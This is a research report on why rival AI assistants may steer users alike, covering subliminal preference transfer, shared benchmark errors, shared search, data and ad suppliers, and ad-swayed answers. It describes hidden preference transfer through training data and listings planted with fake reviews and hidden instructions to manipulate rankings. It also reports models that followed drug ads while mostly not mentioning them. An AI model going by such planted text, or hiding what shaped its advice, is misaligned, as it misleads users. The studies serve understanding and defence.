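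Part of the hidden signal is in how often each number appears in the teacher's lists. When Tang and colleagues replaced the lists with random numbers that preserved only these frequencies, students in the Pythia family still acquired between 40% and 92% of the preference. OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%, so the order or context of the numbers mattered more for them.

Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as fragile. In their experiments it depended on LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and adding a small number of new ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of new weights and disappeared when they retrained the whole model. Tang and colleagues, however, produced it by retraining a whole Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the full explanation. Both groups agree that the result is sensitive to how the student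 model is trained.

Subliminal learning is a more plausible cause of correlated steering between two products built on the same open-weight model than between ChatGPT and Gemini, whose vendors train their own base models. Training on prose may transfer more of a model's preferences to an unrelated model than training on numbers does. Tang and colleagues cite two studies, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which preferences passed from one model family to another through ordinary text that had been filtered.

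Transfer also depended on the method of distillation, and was more consistent when the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next word. A partner with complete access to a model could obtain those probabilities, while an ordinary customer might see only the finished answers. Apple's executives have spoken only of using Gemini's outputs, which could mean the probabilities or the finished answers.

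### What a vendor can change

A vendor that builds on someone else's model still controls the further training, the instructions and the sources of current information. Bommasani and colleagues' experiments suggest that thorough retraining makes models less alike than a light addition does. A light addition may change little, as with Meta's Llama models. Kim and colleagues compared a Llama model that can process images with a closely related text-only model, and the two gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

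Whether a model shows a preference can depend on its system prompt, the text a vendor typically inserts before each conversation to tell the model which product it is and how to behave. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves. The trained model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as during training, but in only 13% when it had none, compared with 9% before training. Two vendors' models could therefore inherit the same preference from a supplier but show it only under one vendor's system prompt.

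Prompt wording can affect a model's output even without any hidden preference. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tried four versions of the prompt for each task and found that rewording produced some variety from a single model.

Testing a supplier's model doesn't reliably show a vendor what its own product will inherit. Tang and colleagues taught teacher models to favour bears by training them on documents about how much people love bears. When they moved the statements about bears from the end of each document to the start, the teacher was about as biased as before, but the student model that learned from it acquired much less of the preference. Writing the statements in the first person made the teacher more biased and the student less biased. It makes more sense for a vendor to test its finished product, ideally against a version that never learned from the supplier's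 model.

For recent events and new products, an assistant's sources may matter more than its base model. Apple answers questions about current events through its World Knowledge Service, so Siri and Gemini could give different answers about last week's news even if they had learned the same things in training.

### Shared mistakes among 350 older models

Kim and colleagues published a large test of how often models make the same mistakes in 2025. It covers more than 350 language models, all of them now old. The researchers used three datasets:

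- 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open models
- 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard that includes many commercial models
- 20 models' ratings of how well a CV fits a job advertisement, for 1,800 pairs

On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. On Hugging Face, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% at random. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by chance.

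The researchers then used a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its agreement when the others stay the same. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on shared mistakes was 13.5 points higher.

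Kim and colleagues warn that models from different companies may be converging as they improve. A less worrying explanation for their shared mistakes is that good models get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes may be mostly on questions with one very tempting wrong option. Good models will also agree on an option that the test marks as wrong when the official answer is mistaken.

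One pair on Helm is hard to explain in either of these ways. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, both got about 22% of the questions wrong, or roughly 3,100. They chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of these and differed on about four. They match more closely than the related Llama models do, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. One product could have been running on the other's model, or the leaderboard could have recorded one model's answers under both names, but the answers alone can't show which happened.

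### How question difficulty changes the result

Nikhil Garg, who worked on that paper, is also an author of its most serious challenge. Jo and colleagues calculated residual correlations for answers from the same two leaderboards. To estimate the models' abilities and the questions' difficulty, they used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the version they used, the chance that model *j* gets question *i* right is:

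$$P(\text{right}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

The model's ability is *θ*, *d* is higher for easier questions, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates able models from weak ones. The function Φ converts the total into a probability, so a total of 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%.

When *a* is 1 and *d* is 0, a model with an ability of 1 has an 84% chance of answering a question correctly, and a model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance. On a harder question, where *d* is −2, their chances are 16% and 2%. The method estimates all these values from the models' answers.

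On Helm, adjusting for difficulty removed most of the excess agreement. For some pairs, the correlation went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The correlations on Hugging Face shrank too.

Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, which turned Helm's 14,042 questions into 56,168 items. A wrong option that attracts nearly every model therefore counts as a difficult item, and agreement on it no longer looks suspicious. This is appropriate if the option would tempt any sensible reader. But if the models all chose it because they were trained on the same mistaken web page, the baseline counts the effect of a shared source as difficulty.

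A baseline that allows for enough factors can account for any agreement. Imagine two assistants that both recommend a particular lock for the same half of requests and omit it for the rest. If each simply had a 50% chance of naming the lock, they would match half the time, so their perfect agreement looks suspicious. But an analyst could instead assume that the lock is clearly worth naming for some requests and clearly not for the others, in which case independent assistants would also agree perfectly. Jo and colleagues prove that such a baseline exists for every possible pattern of right and wrong answers. In their data, the unexplained correlation on both leaderboards moved towards zero as they allowed for more kinds of ability in each model.

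Measured agreement depends as much on which models are included as on the baseline. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement fell to the level of noise, although one would expect these models to be the most alike. The method estimated question difficulty from the performance of OpenAI's models, so their shared weaknesses appeared as question difficulty. The similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies.

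The researchers got the same result when they tested models they had trained themselves. Forty models of one type, all predicting people's incomes, seemed unrelated until they added other types for comparison.

An auditor who compares only ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude could make this mistake. The auditor therefore needs a comparison from outside the group, such as an assistant with different training data or a recommendation method that uses no language model. The Dutch voting aids served as the outside comparison in the October 2025 test.

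Some similarity remains on Hugging Face, whose models come from a more varied set of developers. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability, the models fell into two clusters. Differences between subjects, such as mathematics and reading, did not explain the clusters. The models' origins, including who had contributed them and which family they belonged to, matched the clusters better. Allowing for the second kind of ability would therefore explain away the similarity the researchers wanted to detect, so they conclude that Hugging Face contains some monoculture. On Helm, they could not tell whether the models were independent or all so similar that the data could not reveal it.

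### Predictions about people and events

Multiple-choice tests are very different from advice, which often has no answer key. Two other sets of tests resemble advice a little more because they involve judgements about people or the future.

Gorecki and Hardt compared 50 models, from small open ones to leading commercial ones, on six prediction tasks. They found real similarity among the models, but people rarely got a bad result from every one. They place the evidence somewhere between all models acting as a single decision-maker and outcomes depending heavily on which model a person faces.

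Kim and colleagues got a more worrying result in a simulation of hiring. Twenty employers each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had ranked people at random. That baseline is unreasonably low, however, because all 20 employers had the same job description and an unsuitable applicant ought to fail everywhere. Rejecting three-quarters of applicants also makes universal rejection more likely than a more lenient cutoff would.

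In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had already been settled. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three act as a single oracle with some noise.

These correlations are much weaker evidence than they look. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast, so the errors of any two models contain the same outcome. Consider two forecasters who ignore the questions and toss separate coins to choose between 30% and 70%. If half the outcomes are "yes", their errors will have a correlation of 0.86, higher than any pair in the paper, although the forecasts are completely independent:

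$$\frac{\text{variance of outcomes}}{\text{variance of outcomes}+\text{variance of forecasts}} = \frac{0.25}{0.25+0.04} \approx 0.86$$

Spiro compares the models' correlations with figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if both were calculated the same way. A test of independence would need to remove the effect of the outcome, for example by measuring the correlation between forecasts separately for questions that resolved "yes" and those that resolved "no". Even then, some of the agreement could come from facts that any informed forecaster would use.

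A better sign of a common lean is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests that similar web text, training on human feedback or similar architectures could make the models' errors alike, but did not test any of these explanations. Before ChatGPT launched, human forecasters' errors followed a similar pattern across topics, which would fit a bias that the models learned from human writing. That comparison covers only five topics, and it too subtracts the same outcomes from both the human and the model forecasts.

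### How much agreement comes from sharing

The Hugging Face regression gives a rough estimate, for the older models, of how much agreement is associated with a shared developer and architecture. Two models of average accuracy chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time if they had different developers and architectures, and about 54% of the time if they shared both. Random choices would match 12.7% of the time, so the related pair is about 41 points above chance. About 27 of those points also appear between models that share neither, and the other 14, about a third, are associated with the shared developer and architecture. The 14 points are not purely the effect of a shared base model, because one company's models often also share training data and methods.

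Newer models still agree more often than some baselines predict. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, by Ross Tieman and Evan Markou, covers 38 models, including some from 2026, on ten sets of questions. Its measure of shared mistakes averaged about 0.14, where 0 means two models agree as often as the baseline predicts and 1 means they agree as much as possible. The baseline allows for tempting wrong options but doesn't clearly allow for some questions being harder than others, so Jo and colleagues' objection may explain part of the excess agreement.

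Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which models would make the same mistakes without knowing how their developers had built them. They ran pairs of answers to open-ended prompts through a file compressor, which saves more space when two texts have similar patterns, and corrected for how often each character appeared. The model pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 for shared mistakes on separate test questions, and those that wrote most differently scored 0.086. Similarity in meaning did not predict shared mistakes, with pairs at the two extremes scoring 0.141 and 0.139. An auditor could use the compression test to choose assistants that are less likely to repeat each other's mistakes, but even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than the baseline predicts.

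None of these figures isolates the effect of shared training data. The Hugging Face regression treats models as unrelated if they come from different companies and have different architectures, even if they were trained on the same web pages. The 27 points include any similarity that comes from those pages, along with the effects of hard questions, tempting options and similar training goals, so they do not measure how alike models would be with no common source. Estimating that would require training otherwise identical models on different text and comparing their answers. Tang and colleagues had such models in the OLMo family, but used them to study how preferences for animals pass between models, not how often the models make the same mistakes.

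## Shared search results, personal data and advertising marketplaces

Search results, personal data and paid placements reach an assistant when someone asks a question, after its vendor has trained the base model. Assistants built on unrelated models can therefore give answers biased in the same direction if one company supplies these inputs to several of them. The inputs also change faster than models do. If a lock maker rewrites its product page or raises its advertising bid one afternoon, the assistants' answers may be different that night.

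### Search results and product data

Suppose someone asks for a good bicycle lock. An assistant with web search typically goes through these steps:

1. It turns the request into one or more search queries.
2. A search system looks for matches in an index, which is a stored and sorted copy of web pages or product listings.
3. The language model reads the matches, picks out some locks and puts them in order.
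4. The assistant writes its answer and usually displays a few of the pages as sources.

Rival assistants can share a search supplier, because a vendor doesn't need its own index. When OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in 2024, it said it relied partly on third-party search providers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) audited shopping advice from ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews, the AI summaries in Google Search. It points out that vendors don't fully document how their search systems select sources, so an outsider usually can't tell whether two assistants use the same index.

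Licensing deals are easier to trace. OpenAI and Google both have agreements for real-time access to Reddit, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, so a thread that praises a particular lock could reach ChatGPT and Gemini at about the same time. OpenAI's partnership with the publisher Axel Springer also lets ChatGPT use material from Politico and Business Insider.

Shops can supply product data directly too. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard for buying from shops through an assistant. Google announced a similar standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, in January 2026. Standards like these leave the ranking of products to each assistant, but they make it easy for a shop to send every assistant the same catalogue, including any wrong prices or flattering descriptions.

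An assistant won't necessarily use a source it can access. Among answers that displayed sources, the audit found Reddit in 35% of Google's AI Overviews but only 8% of answers from Gemini, which Google also makes. ChatGPT's most frequent sources were two review sites, TechRadar and Tom's Guide.

Assistants also discard most of what they find. The developer version of ChatGPT, which reveals more about its searches than the consumer version, retrieved pages from about 13 websites per question on average and cited about 3 of them. If a rival assistant picked 3 sites at random from the same 13, the two answers would have no source in common 42% of the time. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini had none in common in 77% of comparisons, so they probably search different pages or favour different kinds of site. Still, a lack of common citations doesn't rule out a common index.

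Assistants with separate search indexes can still find the same slant if it is widespread on the web. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, all conditions linked to stem cell treatment. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. If clinics that sell a treatment write most of the pages about it, any search engine will return many of those pages. The same pages could also have been in the models' training data, and the test does not separate the effect of training data from that of search.

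### Rewriting one page to move several models

Sellers have begun to rewrite their pages so that AI assistants will favour them, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. This could steer assistants in a correlated way if one rewrite works on several of them. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether one does.

The study used 2,000 shopping requests, based on posts in a Reddit forum about durable products, and matched each with ten Amazon listings. For each request, a language model rewrote one randomly chosen listing without seeing the request. Five models then ranked the ten listings, once with the original text and once with the rewrite. The table shows how many places the rewritten listing rose or fell on average.

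| Who rewrote the listing, and how | GPT-5 | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, to rank higher | +0.41 | +0.65 | +0.13 | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Llama, to rank higher | +0.35 | +0.22 | +0.15 | +0.31 | +0.75 |
| Claude, to rank higher | −0.20 | +0.72 | +0.45 | +0.77 | +1.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini, to rank higher | −0.40 | −0.49 | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.07 |
| GPT-4.1, in the style of an advertisement | −2.02 | −2.29 | −1.94 | −1.70 | −1.17 |
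| GPT-4.1, as a short story | −4.38 | −4.42 | −4.44 | −4.23 | −4.35 |

A single rewrite can therefore move all five models in the same direction. In the rows where every model responded well, the gains are less than one place, and GPT-5's gain of 0.13 with Gemini is only about twice its standard error. The losses are much larger. A listing picked at random from ten starts in position 5.5 on average, so a fall of 4.4 places puts it almost last with every model. Bagga and colleagues included the short story as an example of what not to do, but it shows how similarly the models respond to a bad rewrite.

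The researchers also had a model improve the rewriting instructions, using feedback from GPT-4.1, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama. They started from 15 very different instructions, which all ended up with similar advice to keep to the facts, use buyers' own words and make the text easy to scan. Most of the new instructions also did better than the old ones with GPT-5 and Claude, which had given no feedback. But much of this improvement came from repairing bad instructions. With GPT-5, the best of the 15 moved a listing up by only 0.11 places compared with the seller's original text.

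Some of this agreement is harmless. A listing that clearly states a lock's weight and security rating gives any adviser more information, and a model that ranks it higher may be serving its user well. The models differed more in how they responded to manipulation. The researchers asked all five to mark down misleading descriptions, then tried tricks such as fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of these attempts, while the other three were easier to fool. A dishonest page might therefore raise a product's ranking with some assistants and lower it with others.

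The experiment gave a fixed set of listings to models standing in for live assistants. In practice, a search system has to find the product first, and personalisation or paid placement may then change the order. The averages also do not show whether the same listing rose with all five models or different listings rose with each. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) found that, in search systems built for the study on Gemini, Claude and GPT models, each model had its own rules for which content it preferred. This fits the results for Claude's rewrites, which did well with four models and badly with GPT-5.

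### How a shared profile works

Personal data can make assistants agree in a way that doesn't show up in their average answers. Suppose a data broker labels half of all drivers as people who don't compare prices, and the operators of two assistants buy the label. The first assistant recommends an expensive insurance policy to 90% of the drivers with the label and 10% of the others. The second recommends it to 60% of the drivers with the label and none of the others.

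Overall, the first assistant recommends the policy to 50% of drivers and the second to 30%, so they look quite different. If each used its own unrelated label, both would recommend the policy to the same driver 15% of the time (0.5 × 0.3). With the common label, both do so 27% of the time, and all of those drivers have the label. When someone with the label asks both assistants, there is a 54% chance that both recommend the expensive policy (0.9 × 0.6). If the broker mislabeled that person, a second opinion is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

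An audit that uses new accounts or invented people, as the Dutch test did, would miss this effect. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would have missed it too, because they collected ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers without logging in and with a fresh browser profile each time.

If two assistants treat someone alike because she has told both of them the same thing, for example that she is a vegetarian, that isn't steering. Much of the information assistants have about people comes from such conversations. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) explains that a chatbot's memory can add facts the user has asked it to remember, and facts the system has inferred from earlier chats, to the text the model reads. Each vendor builds its own memory, so user profiles stay separate unless the vendors get data from the same outside company.

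### What chatbots send to advertising companies

Two groups of researchers found in 2026 that chatbots send a lot of data to outside companies. Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded their browser's traffic. Seventeen chatbots shared information with at least one outside company. Fifteen sent the conversation's address or identifier, which lets a company link other data to that chat but doesn't reveal what the user wrote. Three sent readable text from the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay what visitors did.

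Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no outside companies, but Google and Meta are themselves advertising companies. Gemini sent the page title, which could include words from the prompt, to Google's own analytics service.

*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 chatbots in May 2026, including some that specialise in health, law or education. Half of the 42 sent conversation titles to trackers, scripts that monitor visitors for advertising or analytics. Nine sent the user's exact words, which on one health chatbot included a message about anxiety and trouble sleeping.

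Many of the leaks seem to be accidental. A chatbot commonly titles each conversation with a summary of the user's question and puts that summary in the web page's title. Trackers read page titles on every kind of site, so the same tracker that reads headlines on a news site may read a summary of someone's medical problem on a chatbot's site.

Four companies received more than 70% of the tracker requests from the 25 general-purpose chatbots. Google alone received over 40%, and Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta received most of the rest. For eight of those chatbots, one company received both the user's email address and the title or text of the conversation. Such a company could build a profile of someone who uses several rival chatbots. The percentages are based on the number of requests, but one request can carry much more information than another.

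Individual results also go out of date quickly. ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers in question by the time Bekos and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment. Jazlan and colleagues found much less tracking in the private modes that some chatbots offer, so users have some control.

Both studies recorded the data that left the user's browser, but neither tested whether data from brokers flows back and changes assistants' recommendations. The insurance example depends on both steps, so it remains only a possibility.

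Personal data affects which ads people see. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertising (*Monetizing Intelligence*, 2026). Koah, an advertising network for chatbots, chooses ads using a person's location and previous chats on the same service. AdExchanger's *One Chatbot's Journey To Introducing Ads That Don't Suck* gives the example of a student who has been doing maths homework and sees an ad for burrito delivery.

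StackAdapt, a company that helps advertisers buy space in ChatGPT, announced in October 2026 that its clients could show further ads on televisions and websites to people who had seen their ads in ChatGPT. Clients can manage these campaigns alongside their own customer records. Rijo (2026) points out in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display* that the announcement does not explain how StackAdapt matches a view in ChatGPT to a person elsewhere. OpenAI says advertisers receive only aggregate data.

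### How an ad gets into ChatGPT

Only some assistants carry ads. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in February 2026, for people on its free and low-cost plans. Microsoft has had ads in the public version of Copilot since 2023, and Perplexity has experimented with them since 2024. Japan Today's *Many AI companies will adopt advertising*, an AFP report from November 2026, adds that Google was considering ads in Gemini and that Anthropic did not plan to have any. A shared advertising marketplace therefore can't explain why ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all recommend the same lock.

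*CHO-Bench* (2026) outlines how ChatGPT chooses its ads:

1. An advertiser sets a budget, a bid and the audience it wants. It also supplies the ad and some "context hints", which help to match the ad to conversations.
2. When a user asks something, OpenAI's system compares the conversation with the available ads and their hints, and ranks the candidates.
3. The eligible ads enter an auction that takes both the bid and the ad's relevance into account.
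4. ChatGPT displays the winning ads as cards below its answer.

The auction is a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In the usual version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the ad with the highest result wins. The winning advertiser pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose one lock maker bids $2 and has a relevance score of 0.9, while another bids $3 but scores 0.5 because its lock is better suited to motorcycles. The first wins by 1.80 to 1.50 and pays about $1.67, because $1.67 × 0.9 is roughly 1.50.

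Advertisers can deal with OpenAI directly or through an intermediary. Criteo, a French advertising company, became the first intermediary in March 2026 and connected about 17,000 advertisers to ChatGPT. By November it was working with OpenAI in 89 countries, and about 3,600 brands had tried AI advertising campaigns. StackAdapt, Adobe, Kargo, Pacvue and the Danish company Adform have similar roles. The partners manage budgets, bidding strategy and the ads, while OpenAI's system decides which ads to deliver (Rijo, 2026, *Adform gains ChatGPT Ads access for clients as OpenAI enters Europe*).

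OpenAI has also signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic to fill unused advertising space in ChatGPT. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that advertisers use the two companies' software to set budgets, place bids and upload ads, but that OpenAI's advertising system keeps control.

If Criteo or Magnite also sold space in a rival assistant, the two assistants would share advertisers but could still choose different ads. The intermediary could make their ads match more often by bidding high on behalf of the same brand in both. The assistants would then share a bidder, though not an auction, and their vendors might not know about it.

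### Networks that serve smaller chatbots

Shared ad selection is more likely among smaller assistants, which may not have the staff or advertisers to run their own auctions. The company adMarketplace has tested a product called AI Discover in Aria, the assistant in the Opera browser. It has since extended the test to partners including Dupe, a search engine for cheap lookalike products, and Sezzle, a payments company that is building a chatbot.

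AdExchanger's *AdMarketplace Is Piloting Performance Ads In AI Chat* describes how adMarketplace selects ads for AI chats. One program scans the chat for products, brands and categories. A second compares these with an index of more than 200 million product ads and ranks possible placements by relevance. The ads appear beside or just below the assistant's answer. In its first six months in Aria, adMarketplace placed more than 2 million ads across roughly 700,000 queries, or about three per query.

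Opera, Dupe and Sezzle are separate companies, but here the same software selects the ads their users see. The test is small, with about ten advertisers and five partner assistants. Because the assistants draw from the same ten advertisers, any two are likely to show the same one often. The chat-scanning program runs on the partner's systems, and adMarketplace says it does not receive users' full prompts, so adMarketplace may know less about each user than the partner does.

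Koah plays a similar role for other chatbots. One of its customers is Luzia, an assistant used mainly in Latin America, whose developer had tried Google's ads and found them better suited to other kinds of app. Advertisers tell Koah which topics they want their ads to appear next to, such as "back to school".

### One auction or three

A simple example shows what a common auction can do. Three assistants each show one ad to someone who asks about locks, and three equally matched lock makers compete for the space. If each assistant runs a separate auction, each lock maker has a one-in-three chance of winning each time. Whoever wins the first auction has a one-in-three chance of winning the second and the same chance of winning the third, so all three assistants show the same ad one time in nine:

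$$3 \times \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{9} \approx 11\%$$

If one common auction chooses the ad for all three assistants, they always show the same one, even if the lock makers bid no more than before and the assistants' vendors never speak to each other. Each lock maker still wins a third of the time, so counting how often each ad appeared in each assistant would show no difference between the two arrangements. To find the difference, an auditor would have to compare the ads the assistants showed in response to the same request.

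The 11% applies only when the advertisers are equally matched. If one wins each auction 60% of the time and the other two win 20% each, three separate auctions have the same winner 23% of the time (0.6³ + 0.2³ + 0.2³). If one always outbids the rest, separate auctions always have the same winner too.

Advertisers' bids are also unlikely to be independent. *Beyond Independent Values* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants hiking boots for a trip to the Alps in October. Every boot maker can tell that this person is ready to buy, so a conversation that is valuable to one is probably valuable to the others. When all the bids rise together, this affects the price more than it affects who wins. But a boot maker with a good model for the Alps has a reason to bid high in every assistant, and this would make separate auctions agree more often than one time in nine.

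A real shared marketplace would produce less than perfect agreement between assistants, because it would usually hold a new auction for each request and the conversations would differ in their wording. An advertiser might also run out of money between requests.

### When an ad changes the answer

A labelled ad below an answer can influence what someone buys, but the reader can ignore it. An ad that changes the answer itself is harder to spot. Sam Cox, adMarketplace's chief product officer, told AdExchanger that people won't trust AI enough to shop in a chat if advertising money affects its recommendations. ChatGPT displays ads separately from the model's text, but readers can't tell from the layout alone whether the model saw the ads.

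*AdSteer* (2026) presents a research method for putting advertising into the answer itself. It adjusts how likely the model is to choose each possible next word as it writes, so that the answer includes a sponsored product. One part of the system decides when to start and stop the adjustment, and another controls how strong it is. If several vendors adopted something like it and bought their ads from the same marketplace, the marketplace's choice of ad would become part of each assistant's advice.

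An ad can also influence a model just by being in the text that the model reads. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this in a study of drug advertising that *The Lancet Digital Health* published on 11 November 2026. As Shryock (2026) describes in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, the researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. The models saw each case either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug ad. The patient's details and the treatment options were the same in both versions.

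The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. Chance is not a plausible explanation for this average difference, given that the study analysed 258,559 responses in total.

The results varied widely between vendors. Jeannot (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments*, a Swiss physician's summary of the paper, gives these figures for models in use in February 2026:

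| Vendor | Models | Increase in choice of the advertised drug |
|---|---|---|
| Google | All three Gemini models | More than 20 percentage points each |
| OpenAI | GPT models | 3 to 18 percentage points |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | No clear effect |

The same ad therefore pushed Google's and OpenAI's models in the same direction, while Anthropic's most advanced models largely resisted it. Assistants that share an advertiser won't necessarily be steered the same way, because models can respond differently to advertising. The study did not establish why the Claude models differed.

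In four combinations of model and case, adding the ad raised the rate at which the model chose the advertised drug from 0% to 100%. Two of the four involved the same drug, dapagliflozin for heart failure, so a patient who checked one of those models against the other would have seen both choose the advertised drug.

The average figures give a rough idea of how often this might happen. If two assistants each independently choose a drug 35% of the time, both will choose it in about 12% of cases. If each chooses it 47.6% of the time, both will choose it in about 23%. The true figure for any pair depends on the vendors and on whether the ad works on both models in the same cases.

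The ads mostly shifted the models' choice among acceptable treatments and did not clearly lead them to recommend unproven supplements or unsuitable drugs. This limits the medical harm but makes the influence harder to detect, because a doctor reviewing a single answer would usually find nothing wrong with it. When the models explained their choice in their own words, they mentioned the ad in only 29.9% of responses, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. When they chose the advertised drug, their responses repeated 52.7% of the ad's arguments, compared with 19.4% otherwise.

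These results do not show that ads in ChatGPT alter its medical advice. The researchers put the ad into the model's input, whereas ChatGPT displays ads below an answer. They also used only one ad and one question per conversation, and did not study what patients or doctors did afterwards.

### Ads in the tools that assistants use

Some ads already reach the model's input through outside tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that lets assistants call services such as a shop's product search. The service returns its results, including any ads, as text that the model reads before it answers.

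In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for such ads in November 2026. Of the 101,363 public MCP services that answered their requests, 579 (0.57%) showed some evidence of advertising, and only 226 returned ads during the test. They could not test services that require a login, so the real number is probably higher, but these ads still seem to be rare.

The ads seldom came through a central advertising marketplace. The researchers identified 173 advertising networks that target AI agents, but only 10 of the services referred to one. The operators of about half the services that returned ads had inserted the ads themselves. Most of these ads were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission when someone buys through them.

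The operator of a popular service could therefore steer several assistants without any advertising network. When the researchers sent the same query to a service repeatedly, the ads were almost identical, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.94. Two assistants that sent the same query would probably get nearly the same ads, unless the service treated them differently, which the researchers did not test. But assistants write their own queries, and the overlap fell by 0.40 when the researchers kept the topic and changed the purpose, for example by asking to buy a product online. An assistant that searched for "bicycle lock" could read quite different ads from one that searched for "buy bicycle lock online".

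Users may never find out about the ads, because the model selects what to pass on. Only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure that Pouryousef and colleagues looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the ad. They propose that MCP services attach a standard tag to every ad, which the assistant's app could display whatever the model wrote. Users would then know that an ad was present, but the ad might still influence the answer. In Omar and colleagues' test, clearly labelled drug ads still changed what the models recommended.

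## How alike the recommendations of rival assistants are

Rival assistants tend to favour the same well-known brands, but their answers to the same shopping question usually cite very different sources and often recommend different products. Studies therefore find a lot of agreement when they compare the brand each assistant names most often, and much less when they compare single answers.

### The brand each system names most

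In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) asked three systems 250 questions about business software, consulting, financial technology, online retail and health technology, such as which payment processor an online store should use. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash answered from what they had learned in training, while Perplexity's sonar-pro searched the web every time. Each system answered every question five times in February 2026 and five times in September. Żatuchin listed ten brands for each industry and, for each question, identified which of them each system named in most of its answers.

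All three systems had the same top brand for 57.2% of the questions in February and 60.8% in September, a rise that could be due to chance. In February, GPT-5.2 and Gemini had the same top brand for 74.0% of questions, and Perplexity matched each of them on about 64%.

The paper compares these figures with a 5.9% baseline from a simulation in which each system kept its usual mix of top brands within an industry but chose among them regardless of the question. For example, if Stripe had been a system's top brand for 40% of the financial questions, the simulated system would choose Stripe 40% of the time, whether the question was about online payments or foreign currency. The real systems agreed much more often, which shows that they respond to questions in similar ways. Any three competent advisers would do the same, so the gap between 5.9% and 57.2% does not measure steering or the effect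 of shared suppliers.

Żatuchin also calculated a baseline that adjusts for each question separately, but rejected it because it automatically predicts full agreement wherever the systems did agree. In their work on benchmarks, Jo and colleagues had the same problem with baselines that adjust for too much.

A system's agreement with itself is a more informative comparison. Żatuchin split each system's five answers to a question into groups of three and two. GPT-5.2 had the same top brand in both groups for 78.4% of questions, Perplexity for 77.6% and Gemini for 88.0%. GPT-5.2 agreed with Gemini almost as often as it agreed with itself. This comparison probably overstates how close agreement between vendors comes to self-agreement, because a top brand based on two or three answers is less reliable than one based on all five.

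Counting only the ten brands on the list could have made the systems look more or less alike than they are. It gave them fewer ways to differ than they would have in an open market, but it also left out any agreement on other brands. For example, every answer to one question about quick grocery delivery named Instacart, which was not on the list.

Software can misidentify brand names. An earlier version of the paper put the February agreement at 41.6%, but its software had counted the consulting firm EY whenever those letters appeared inside words such as "they" and "key". It found EY in 2,912 answers, while the corrected count was 437. Correcting this and several other faults raised the agreement to 57.2%.

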